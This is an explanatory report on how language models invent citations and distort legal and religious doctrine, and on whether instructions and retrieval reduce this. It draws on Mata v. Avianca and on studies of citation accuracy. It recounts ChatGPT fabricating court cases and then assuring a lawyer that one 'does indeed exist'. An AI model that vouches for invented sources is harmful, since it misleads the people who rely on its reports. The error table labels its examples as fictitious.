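# Do instructions and retrieval stop language models from inventing citations and distorting doctrine? The evidence from law and religion

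## What it means for a language model to invent a source or distort a teaching

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. People ask these models about law, religion and science through chatbots like ChatGPT and specialised research tools, and the answers often include references. Some of these references are to court cases or journal papers that do not exist, and others are to real texts that do not support the answer.

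Law and religion are good fields for studying the problem because both have canonical texts, which a community treats as authoritative and whose wording is fixed, such as a statute in force or the Qur'an. A reader can check a model's answer against these texts. The source of a statement also matters a great deal in both fields. A rule cited in a US court brief has authority because a particular court established it. In Islam, a hadith, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, comes with an isnād, the chain of people who passed it on. *The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) argues that an invented isnād is more than a factual error because the history of transmission gives the report its authority. El Ganadi documented several recurring errors, including fabricated hadith reports, in Digital Maktaba, a project building an AI-assisted digital library around an Arabic-script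 collection in Palermo.

### Mata v. Avianca

One lawsuit made the problem of invented citations widely known. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases and turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine". He typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT responded with cases it had made up.

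A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief on March 1, 2023 without looking up any of the authorities it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. When the court demanded copies, the two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked the chatbot whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big US legal databases.

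Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 22 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) lists six nonexistent decisions and imposes a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. Castel added that the record would look quite different if they had come clean when Avianca first raised doubts. The story went viral, according to Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), and Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned AI "hallucinations" in his annual report on the federal judiciary.

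### How a model writes a citation from memory

Schwartz mistook a language model for a search engine, which looks up existing records. A language model working closed-book, with no documents or search to draw on, instead generates an answer using internal numbers that were adjusted in training until its predictions fit a huge body of text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

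Take a citation to a US appeals court decision. After "v." a surname or a company name is likely. Then come a comma, a volume number, "F.3d" for the third series of the Federal Reporter, a page number, a court and a year. Every federal citation in the training text reinforced this pattern. The page on which one particular case begins appears only in texts that cite that case, and there may be very few of them. So training fixes the form firmly and the content weakly or not at all, and the procedure puts a number in the page slot either way. (Training also tends to reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.)

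*Varghese* came with a reporter citation, 925 F.3d 1339, and a docket number, 18-13694. Both look right, but Castel found that they belong to other cases. The docket number is that of *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the reporter citation is that of *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different court decided. Two of the three judges named on the panel do sit on the Eleventh Circuit, which supposedly decided *Varghese*.

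*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) measured this separately for each part of a reference. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were right, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. The more often other authors had cited a paper, the more accurately the model reproduced its reference, and above roughly 1,250 citations the copy was nearly verbatim. The model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than it did co-authors and journals. Accuracy on the year was unrelated to citation count, and Niimi guesses that the model supplies a year typical of the topic. This is a small sample from one model, but a similar pattern appears in law. In tests that Stanford HAI describes, three older models made more errors about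 district court cases than about Supreme Court cases, which other texts discuss far more.

A model can also meet a prompt's date requirement with references that mostly can't be found. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had four models, all now old, write references closed-book, then looked up each one in two scholarly databases. With no extra constraint, 23.5% of GPT-4o's references matched a real publication. When the prompt demanded papers from a set span of recent years, only 1.9% matched, even though just 0.1% of the references were dated outside that span.

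### Five kinds of error

"Hallucination" is a poor label for invented sources and distorted teachings. El Ganadi rejects it because it suggests faulty perception, when the model perceives nothing and simply produces probable text. The term can also be used too loosely. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) points out that LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Five narrower terms work better. The ten model answers in the table are fictitious examples.

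| Error | Definition | Legal example | Religious example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented source | A cited case, verse, hadith, book or paper that does not exist | Cites *Pellworth v. Tidewater Ferries* (9th Cir. 2011). There is no such case. | Cites Qur'an 115:3. The Qur'an has 114 chapters. |
| Corrupted citation | A reference to a real work with wrong details | Gives *Miranda v. Arizona* as 348 U.S. 436. The volume is 384. | Places the Throne Verse at Qur'an 2:225. It is 2:255. |
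| Misquotation | Words presented as a quotation that differ from the real text | Quotes *Brown v. Board of Education* as calling separate schools "always unlawful". The opinion has "inherently unequal". | Quotes Matthew 5:3 as "Blessed are the poor in wealth". The verse has "poor in spirit". |
| Misgrounded claim | A statement attached to a real source that does not support it | Says, correctly, that a poor defendant facing a felony charge has a right to a free lawyer, but cites *Brown*, a case on school segregation. | Says, correctly, that the Qur'an forbids usury, but cites 2:183, a verse on fasting. |
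| Distorted doctrine | A rule or teaching misstated, credited to the wrong school or court, or presented as settled when it is in dispute | Says that a US federal jury can convict by majority vote. The verdict must be unanimous. | Says that the Eastern Orthodox Church teaches papal infallibility, which is a Roman Catholic doctrine. |

Real outputs mix these errors, and *Mata* contains all five. The fake *Varghese* opinion cites *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.*, which does not exist. It credits a real Third Circuit decision to the Second Circuit. It quotes words that do not appear in *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court case, and relies on another, *Begier v. I.R.S.*, for a point about bankruptcy that the case never discusses. On doctrine, ChatGPT first told Schwartz that the answer depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, but Castel noted that courts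 have generally read the Convention as seeking a uniform time limit.

A reader can detect an invented source by searching for it and not finding it. Detecting a misgrounded claim takes more work, because the reader has to open the source and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than fabrication for that reason. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways a citation can misrepresent a real paper into nine categories. Some errors are crude, such as a changed number or a reversed finding. Others take judgment to identify, such as when the citing sentence stretches a result about Twitter to all social media, or when the source supports only half of the sentence. When two of the researchers labelled the same samples independently, their agreement was 0.63 on one batch and 0.76 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect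 and 0 is chance. That is decent agreement, but it leaves room for dispute about borderline cases.

People make these errors too. A 2015 review of the medical literature, cited by Liu and colleagues, estimated that about a quarter of references failed in some way to support the sentence citing them, and that 11.9% failed badly.

### System prompts

A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the user's question, usually out of the user's sight. The operator of a religious chatbot might write, "Cite a verse only if you are certain of its number. If you have no source, say so." The model processes this text together with the question, and developers train models to give it particular weight. Users can put similar instructions in their own messages, and "prompting" refers to both.

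An instruction, like any earlier text, shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow. It can make abstention more likely, meaning that the model declines to answer or reports that it found nothing, as in "I have no source for this." But it cannot supply a docket number that the model never learned. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave any uncertain field blank, and 85 of the 100 references still had something wrong with them. However, Niimi also asked for five papers and no explanation, which left the model little room to give fewer.

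### Retrieval, step by step

In retrieval, also known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, software finds passages in a collection or on the web and gives them to the model before it answers. The model can then draw on those passages as well as what it learned in training. Errors can enter at every step. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a typical system and traced its failures to the step that caused them.

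1. Split the texts. Software cuts each document into short passages, or chunks. A cut in the wrong place strips a chunk of its context. Leung and colleagues asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, and the system missed the chunk with the answer because it spoke only of "the country". A cut between a legal rule and its exception invites distorted doctrine in the same way.

2. Index them. A separate model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, an embedding. Chunks whose lists lie close together are more likely to come up in the same search, as *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) explains. Many systems keep a keyword index as well, which is better at exact strings like docket numbers. The index should also record each chunk's court, date or verse number. A wrong or missing label here can become a corrupted citation later.

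3. Search. The system turns the question into one or more queries and fetches the nearest chunks, and often a further model reorders them by relevance. Similar wording is no guarantee of authority, though. As Magesh and colleagues stress, a passage can match the question closely and still come from the wrong jurisdiction or the wrong period. The result is a misgrounded claim or an outdated rule.

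4. Insert the passages. Only the top few chunks go into the prompt with the question. Leung and colleagues asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The search had found the chunk with the eight-year sentence, but it ranked too low to reach the model, and the answer named the defendant with four years.

5. Generate. The model writes its answer token by token, exactly as before, except that the passages now make matching words more probable. Everything it absorbed in training still has an influence. It can misquote a passage, or fill a gap that the passages leave. In one test the documents were silent on whether a company had raised money in a certain month, and the answer was that it had raised none.

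6. Attach citations. Either the model writes the references itself or software links each claim to a chunk. A database connection does not settle the matter, since a model may still fabricate or corrupt bibliographic details while it processes the search results, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns. The usual safeguard, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its own version of these steps, is to show the sources beside the answer so that readers can check.

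Failures at different steps can compound. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a retrieval tool for lawyers, about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The question had a false premise, which a good answer must reject. The tool offered a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had written the opinion, and hardly anyone had ever cited it.

In agentic retrieval, the model chooses what to look up, reads the results and searches again. The steps are the same as in ordinary retrieval, but the model repeats some of them and can recover from a bad first search.

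### Counting the errors

A claim-level rate is the share of individual claims that are false or unsupported. An answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim. The two can differ widely for the same system. If 2% of claims are wrong, each answer contains 20 claims, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About 33% of answers would therefore contain at least one error.

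Treating errors as independent is a simplification. If the errors all fell in the same few answers, only 2% of answers would be affected. If no answer had more than one, 40% would be. Real errors cluster. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the bibliographic records of 931 papers and scored about eight fields per record, such as author, title and year. The models got 83.6% of fields right. If errors were independent, about 24% of records would be entirely correct (0.836⁸). In fact, 50.9% were, partly because a model that had picked the wrong paper got author, title and venue wrong together.

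Other studies calculate rates per citation, but some citations are hard to verify. Zhao and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out between 36% and 61% of the references in most of their tests. They checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated. The headline figure depends heavily on whether such references count as invented. Error rates also depend on whether refusals are included. If a tool declines 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the rest wrong, its error rate is 10% of questions or 20% of answers.

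Even "grounded" has two meanings. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it sticks to the passages supplied. Magesh and colleagues also require those passages to be the law that governs the question, so they would not count an answer as grounded if it faithfully reported a ruling from the wrong state. Readers therefore cannot directly compare percentages from studies that use different definitions.

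### Three remedies and where their supporters disagree

Developers can instruct the model to cite only what it can support and otherwise abstain. They can also use retrieval to give it the texts, or check the finished answer outside the model, for instance with software that looks up every case number in a court database. Many products combine these methods, but supporters of the methods disagree about which one prevents errors.

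People disagree about whether a strict prompt makes answers more accurate or only makes refusals more common. They also disagree about whether a model with retrieval abstains when the collection does not contain the answer, or fills the gap from memory and attaches a real citation. Other disputes are whether a fixed scripture is easier to protect than a body of law that changes with every ruling, and whether newer models are making the whole problem smaller. The case for outside checking is strong for invented sources, which a lookup exposes at once, but weaker for distorted doctrine, because no database lists every way to misstate a teaching.

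## The case for instructing the model how to cite

Supporters of prompting argue that a model has often learned more than its first answer shows, and that the wording of a request affects how much of that knowledge it uses. On this view, an instruction can help without teaching the model anything. A model asked for ten cases may invent some to reach that number. A different request might lead it to list fewer, to stay close to a text it has memorised, or to check a draft and remove the mistakes. A developer can add such a request to any model with a few lines of text, and can keep it when adding retrieval or outside checks later.

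The simplest instructions tell the model to cite only what it can support and otherwise to say it doesn't know, which should filter out references it learned only weakly. Of two more elaborate methods from 2023, one names a source for the model to answer from, and the other has the model draft an answer and then check it. The models tested then are long out of date, so the reasons the methods worked matter more now than the scores.

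### Answering "according to" a source

Models memorise long stretches of text that appear often in their training data, and much of that text is reliable. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) tried to make models draw on this text by adding a sentence to each question. The best version was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." The model answered from memory, without retrieving any documents.

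The QUIP-Score was invented to measure this effect. It is the percentage of 25-character runs in an answer, each about five words long, that appear verbatim in the chosen collection. Wikipedia pages score 99.9, and a random sample of other documents scores about 17. On one set of factual questions, the added sentence raised ChatGPT's score from 32.8 to 37.0. Asking for information from Reddit instead lowered it to 26.5, which is good evidence that the model was responding to the meaning of the request and not just to a longer prompt. Across the other models and question sets, quoting rose by 5% to 105%.

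Answers that quoted more were less likely to contain falsehoods. When the researchers checked 50 answers from each quarter of the scale by hand, they found hallucinations in 20% of the lowest-scoring group and 6% of the highest. This is a correlation, though, and the direct effect on accuracy was small, with ChatGPT's share of correct answers on the same factual questions rising from 32.9% to 33.9%.

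In a test on US tax law, naming the tax code as the source tripled ChatGPT's quoting score, from 4.4 to 13.3, and its accuracy on a set of tax cases rose from 52% to 55%. A lawyer would want more than this, because the score only measures whether the model's wording appears somewhere in the code, and a wrong section number would not lower it. A genuine quotation may also fail to answer the question, as Weller and colleagues point out. The prompt did not help the smallest models they tested, and *Verifiable by Design* (2024) found only a slight effect on a small Llama 2 model, whose quoting score rose from 34.9 to 36.2. Training the same model to prefer answers with more quotation raised the score to 54.5.

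### Drafting an answer, then checking it

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model do all the work in four steps:

1. Draft an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York City, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. Write a question to test each claim, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
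3. Answer those questions. The answers were Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. Revise the draft. Trump stayed on the list and the other two came off.

The method works because a model that gets a fact wrong in a long answer can still get it right when asked about it alone. On 56 list questions like this one, about 17% of the names Meta's Llama 65B drafted were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

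Checking cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. The results for biographies were better. The share of statements that an automatic fact-checker accepted rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of statements fell from 16.6 to 12.3. This means true statements fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 and false ones from about 7.3 to 3.5, so most of what the model deleted was false. Telling a model to think step by step didn't help on these tasks.

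The model generally checked its draft better when it could not see the draft while answering the questions, because it tended to repeat whatever was in front of it. When it answered each question separately, open questions also worked better than yes/no questions. In some informal examples, ChatGPT agreed with a yes/no question whether the fact in it was right or wrong. In *Mata*, Schwartz used the weaker kind of question when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. Asking "Which court decided *Varghese*, and in what year?" in a fresh conversation would have been a better test.

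It might still have failed, because the model checks its answer against the same memory that produced it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the model may therefore confirm a wrong answer without any sign of error. In the biography test, Perplexity AI, a commercial system with retrieval, still did better on very rare facts, and most court rulings are very rare in this sense.

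### Warning the model about planted falsehoods

Sometimes the false statement comes from the user. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short medical cases and planted one made-up test, sign or disease in each. They counted any answer that elaborated on the invented detail as an error. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* reports that the inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin", and that a chatbot described the nonexistent "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder.

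With default settings, the six models made this error in 66% of cases on average. Adding a cautionary prompt reduced the average to 44%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the prompt as a one-line reminder that the information supplied might be inaccurate. With the prompt, the error rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token, had no significant effect.

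This is one of the better results for prompting. The warning didn't identify any false term or supply any medical facts. It seems to have made the models more likely to flag an unfamiliar term, which suggests that they already had some unused ability to do so. A question about a fictional judge or a nonexistent hadith poses the same kind of problem. But the models are old, the subject is medicine, and an error rate of 44% after the warning is still very high.

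### Naser's audit of 69,557 citations

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) is one of the largest tests so far of citation without retrieval. It covered ten models and 101 topics in structural engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI, and ran each prompt three times. Software searched three scholarly databases for each of the 69,557 citations and scored the best match out of 100, mostly on how similar the titles were. Citations whose best match scored under 80 counted as hallucinated. By this measure, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

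Those rates include citations to real sources. More than half of the failed citations (58.3%) scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 references in that band, it confirmed 71 as real. Lowering the passing score to 65 cuts the range of rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Only 6.0% of the failures resembled no indexed publication. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references. That is probably right, though a made-up title built from stock phrases will also resemble some real title, so some citations with middling scores may be entirely invented.

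When the prompt asked for recent advances, 74.1% of citations failed, compared with 55.0% when it asked for the most important and influential papers. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Naser attributes this to older, much-discussed papers appearing more often in training data. By the same logic, asking for the leading case on a point of law should be safer than asking for the latest one, but Naser did not test law or the humanities.

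The failure rates of 74.1% and 55.0% by framing cannot average to the 41.7% found across the whole audit, so they must describe a different set of citations from the rates by model. Naser does not explain the difference, but the study's appendix suggests a reason. In a further condition, the models picked five papers from a list of candidates instead of recalling them from memory. Those citations were presumably nearly all real, so including them in each model's total would lower its failure rate. The test statistic for the framing gap supports this explanation, since it fits about 23,000 citations if the two groups were of similar size. Naser may instead have counted each distinct title once for the framing comparison, which would raise those rates because real titles recur from run to run more than false ones do. Either way, the range of 11.4% to 56.8% probably understates how often these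 models fail when they write references from memory.

The appendix also shows that every request for references from memory already contained a strict instruction. The system prompt included the sentence "Only cite papers you are confident exist", followed by "List at least 8 papers." A model confident of only five papers could not obey both. GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano had the lowest failure rates and produced about 3,500 and 3,300 citations, while the other eight models each produced between 6,800 and 9,000. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when confident. If so, they followed the first sentence over the second, and telling a model to cite only what it can support works well if the model has the right training. The audit cannot confirm this, because Naser never ran the prompt without the first sentence.

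### Is invention "induced, not intrinsic"?

Naser also had the models explain each topic without references. The software found no formal citations in 3,030 such answers. Naser therefore concludes that citation hallucination is "an induced, not intrinsic, phenomenon", to be reduced by managing particular requests rather than by fixing some deep tendency in the model.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Naser calls the condition "unprompted", but its system prompt included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the user's message repeated the ban. A proper control would have asked the question without mentioning citations. The result does show that ten models complied with the ban all 3,030 times, which is arguably more useful to the case for instructions. An operator who wants a chatbot never to produce a reference can apparently get that with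 one line in the system prompt.

A ban on citations doesn't help the people who most need references. Schwartz had to ask for cases, because a brief without authority is useless to a court. A believer who wants to know whether a practice rests on a hadith has to ask which one. If asking for sources triggers invention, ordinary legal and religious work will trigger it. A ban may also not stop the model from distorting doctrine. Naser did not check whether the 3,030 explanations were true, and an answer that misstates a rule and cites nothing is harder to check than one with a bad reference.

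The "induced" claim is more convincing in a narrower form. How often a model invents citations depends heavily on what the request demands, such as recent papers or a minimum number of them. Users control some of those demands. A lawyer who asks for "any cases you are sure of, even if that is none" removes one cause of invented cases.

### Repeating the prompt and comparing the answers

Naser found that running the same prompt several times, across models or within one, helps distinguish real citations from invented ones. Of the titles that only one model cited, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. Within a single model, 28.6% of citations that appeared in only one of three runs were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

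The reason is that a well-learned reference comes out much the same on every run, while a guess varies. A user can therefore separate the two without opening a database, at the cost of sending the prompt three times. (Naser also trained a classifier on the text of the references alone. Shown one real and one hallucinated reference, it would rank them correctly about 88% of the time. Hallucinated references tended to list fewer authors.)

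These numbers may include citations that models picked from a supplied list. If so, part of the agreement came from models choosing among the same real papers, and the filter would do less well on references written from memory. Agreement between closely related models is also weaker evidence. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs did, so they could share a mistake. The filter also discards real but obscure works, which a legal researcher may badly need, and a title that five models agree on may still not support the claim it is cited for.

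### Instructions for questions of faith

The best recent evidence on religious answers comes from the Faith & Moral Guidance Benchmark (FMG-Bench), presented in *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026). Chao wrote 120 scenarios in which a Christian asks for guidance. Twenty-five concern core beliefs such as the Trinity, 35 concern serious disagreements between churches, such as infant baptism, and 25 concern matters on which Christians can comfortably differ. The remaining 35 are pastoral situations, including abuse and self-harm. Chao's three-level ranking of doctrine comes from Protestant teaching, but the scoring rules adapt when a question is about Catholic or Orthodox belief.

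Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered under four settings. The first gave no guidance. The second, "guided", told the model to show its reasoning, cite only grounding it could support, respect the user's choices, and refer people at risk to human help. The third added the user's religious tradition. The fourth also asked the model to bring out disagreements among faithful Christians. Each setting produced 2,198 answers, including answers to reworded and pressured versions of some questions. A panel of three smaller models scored the answers from 0 to 100 on several dimensions and flagged specific faults. A flag counted if at least two panel members raised it.

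| Setting | Overall score | Grounding score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| Guided | 91.1 | 88.5 |
| Guided, with the user's tradition | 90.9 | 87.7 |
| Guided, with tradition and comparison | 89.0 | 85.1 |

The grounding score covers most of the errors that matter here: invented claims, fabricated citations, distorted Scripture and unsupported claims of consensus. Guided instructions raised it by 4.2 points. The overall score rose for all 14 models, by 2.1 to 5.8 points, and the weaker models generally gained more. Answers also became more consistent when the user reworded the question, applied pressure or slipped in a false premise. One kind of distorted doctrine, treating a core belief as just one option among many, became less common. The judges flagged it in 54 unguided answers and 38 guided ones.

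Asking the model to compare perspectives then undid most of the improvement in grounding. The judges flagged 54 of those answers, about 2.5%, for what Chao calls a "hallucinated source claim", which means crediting a council, theologian, denomination or event with a position it did not hold. By this report's definitions, some of these would be invented sources and many would be misgrounded claims or distorted doctrine. Chao lists only the most frequent flags and gives no count of this one for the other three settings. The lowest count listed is 31, so the missing counts were presumably no higher, and Chao says that comparison introduced the problem.

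The prompt in the comparison setting still told the model to cite only what it could support. But the model now also had to say what Baptists, Catholics and Orthodox Christians each believe, and every added position was another chance to attribute the wrong view to a group. Naser's prompt had the same conflict, since it called for caution but demanded eight papers. A developer who wants the caution to work should probably look first at what else the prompt demands. Comparison helped more on disagreements between churches, where it scored 2.2 points above no guidance, than on core beliefs, where it was ahead by only 0.3.

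The size of these gains should be treated as provisional. The guided setting combined several instructions, so it is unclear how much of the rise in grounding came from the one about citations. The biggest gain, 10.8 points, was in referring people to human help, which the instructions explicitly asked for and the judges explicitly rewarded.

The judges were also lenient. Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers, among them a Southern Baptist pastor, a Catholic theologian and an Orthodox priest, and compared their scores with the judges' on 30 of the scenarios. The judges gave the higher score 92.3% of the time. On average, they scored answers 6.5 points higher than the reviewers did with no guidance, 9.0 points higher under the guided setting and 12.3 points higher under comparison. Subtracting these gaps from the overall scores reduces the guided gain from 4.0 points to about 1.5 and puts comparison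 almost 4 points below no guidance, though this correction is crude because the gaps come from a subset of the scenarios. Chao expects the guided setting to remain better than no guidance but accepts that the size of the gain may be inflated.

The simulated reviewers also flagged 152 hallucinated source claims that the judges had missed. The reviewers may have been too strict, and GPT-5.4 was one of the 14 models tested. When the paper appeared in May 2026, Chao was still recruiting ministers, theologians and chaplains to review the answers.

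## The case for giving the model the sources

A well-chosen instruction can make a model more careful with what it has learned, but models retain little from training about most court rulings. Supporters of retrieval argue that if software gives the model the right passage, the model can copy a reference instead of recalling it, and the reader can check the answer against the same passage. Legal publishers were selling products built on this idea within months of the *Mata* sanctions.

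### The publishers' promise

In October 2023 LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in the United States, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The tool searched the company's own collection of legal texts and checked each citation against Shepard's, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. It ran on versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4, so the promise depended mostly on the search and the citation checks. In the same announcement, LexisNexis also made the weaker claim that the tool "minimizes the risk of invented content".

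Its competitors were just as confident. In a 2023 statement quoted by Magesh and colleagues, Casetext said that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". The company explained that it had limited CoCounsel to answering from reliable databases or not answering at all. In Legal Current's *Generative AI Insights from Joel Hron*, an interviewer asked Hron, of Thomson Reuters, whether the company's use of ChatGPT would produce fake citations like those in *Mata*. Hron said no and gave retrieval as the reason, but added that developers also have to make the model refuse when it lacks the information to answer.

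The case for giving the model the sources is strongest for citations. Each passage in a publisher's collection carries labels for the case name, court, volume and page. Software can print those labels beside the answer, so the model doesn't have to write the citation. If the model does write it, it can copy the details from the prompt. A reference needs to appear only once in the prompt, whereas Niimi's test suggests that it must appear many times in the training data for a model to reproduce it from memory.

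Retrieval also keeps the law in a collection outside the model, so a publisher can add yesterday's ruling, or mark an old one as overruled, without retraining the model. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen describes the product's citations as coming from a "closed universe" of LexisNexis content.

### Looking up a verse instead of remembering it

The Qur'an allows a direct comparison between memory and lookup, because its text is fixed and anyone can check a model's output against it. In *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026) had a range of models produce verses and counted exact matches. Most of the small open models matched less than 1% of the time, and the best commercial ones reached 69%. The test is demanding because the researchers treat wrong diacritics, the small marks that show vowels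 in Arabic, as a form of hallucination. Some of the failures may therefore be wrong marks rather than wrong words, though in scripture even a wrong mark is a misquotation.

Alghifari and colleagues then gave smaller models a tool for querying a database in SQL. To find the Throne Verse, for example, a model would write a query for chapter 2, verse 255, and the database would return the stored text. Accuracy rose above 95%. With the lookup, a model small enough for a mosque or a library to run on its own computers did better than the best commercial model did from memory. The researchers call the result preliminary, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

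The lookup works this well because the request identifies the verse. Most people who ask a religious question don't know which verse they need, and finding it is much harder than reproducing it. *Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge* (2025) covers 881 questions about 200 verses. Fanar-1-9B, an Arabic-centred language model, named the right verse 15.6% of the time. An embedding search returned the right verse in its top five results 45.1% of the time.

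That comparison favors the search, which had five guesses to the model's one. For a fairer estimate, we can use the search's mean reciprocal rank, which was 0.341. This score counts 1 when the right verse comes first, ½ when it comes second, ⅓ when it comes third and so on, averaged over all questions. Together with the top-five figure, it suggests that the first result was right for roughly 20% to 30% of questions. So the search probably beat the model's memory, but by much less than the raw percentages suggest. A system that passed the top five verses to a model would have left out the right one for more than half of the questions.

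### Letting the model search again

Agentic retrieval is meant to deal with a poor first search. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary retrieval and closed-book answers in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, using a benchmark of 3,810 short questions in Arabic and English. They took most of the material from existing collections, including multiple-choice exams, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite it as open questions so that a model could not score by guessing among options. Each question has one accepted answer. GPT-4.1 also graded the responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

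The index stored each of the Qur'an's 6,236 verses as a separate record with its chapter and verse number. This avoids some common problems with dividing a text into chunks, since no verse is split and every record has an exact reference. In ordinary retrieval, the system found the five verses closest to the question and put them in the prompt. In the agentic version, the model had four tools, which let it search the whole Qur'an by meaning, search within one chapter, read a particular verse, or get information about a chapter.

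One of the questions concerns when Fajr, the dawn prayer, begins. An agentic run on it goes roughly like this:

1. The system prompt lists the tools and tells the model to search for relevant verses and cite them.
2. The model writes a tool call in a fixed format, perhaps a search for "beginning of dawn".
3. Software runs the search and adds the matching verses to the text that the model is working from.
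4. The model can open one of those verses in full or search within its chapter.
5. The model writes its answer, with references.

With ordinary retrieval, the judge marked the answer from Qwen3 4B, a small open model, incorrect. With the tools, the same model answered that Fajr begins at true dawn, when dawn becomes clearly distinct from night, and cited Qur'an 2:187. That verse is mostly about fasting, so a single search for a question about prayer could easily rank it too low.

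The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over Arabic and English. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Closed-book | Closed-book, after extra training | Ordinary retrieval | Agentic retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 48.9 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 35.4 | 38.2 | 41.2 | not given |
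| ALLaM-7B | 37.8 | 39.6 | 40.8 | not given |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.7 | no extra training | 51.5 | 57.3 |

Qwen3 4B's score rose from 21.9% to 48.9%, but only part of that gain came from retrieval. Before adding retrieval, Bhatia and colleagues trained the three smaller models further on Islamic questions and answers. Of Qwen3's 27-point gain, about 9 points came from that training, 8 from ordinary retrieval and 10 from the tools. Fanar-2-27B is a cleaner comparison because it had no extra training. It gained 2.9 points from ordinary retrieval and another 5.8 from the tools. Ordinary retrieval added barely a point to ALLaM-7B's score.

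Even so, this is good evidence for letting a model search. The agentic system had only two turns, one to gather evidence and one to answer, which is very few by current standards. With the tools, Qwen3 4B matched the closed-book score of a model almost seven times its size. In *Islamic Large Language Models*, Mouhoub (2026) similarly expects that a small model with retrieval and citation checks may outperform a larger one on narrow religious tasks. Mouhoub calls retrieval "a design requirement" for Islamic AI because people expect a religious answer to rest on evidence.

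The tools also nearly closed the gap between Arabic and English. Closed-book, Qwen3 4B answered 15.8% of the Arabic questions correctly and 27.9% of the English ones. With agentic retrieval, it answered 49.6% and 48.2% correctly. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to the model relying on the same verses in both languages.

The grader is instructed to check whether a response agrees with the accepted answer, but not whether the cited verse supports it. The benchmark therefore mainly tests for distorted doctrine, and a model could score well while citing the wrong verses for correct rulings. Bhatia and colleagues do warn about "citation laundering", which presumably refers to misgrounded claims. The grader also agreed with human judges on only 79% of a 200-question sample.

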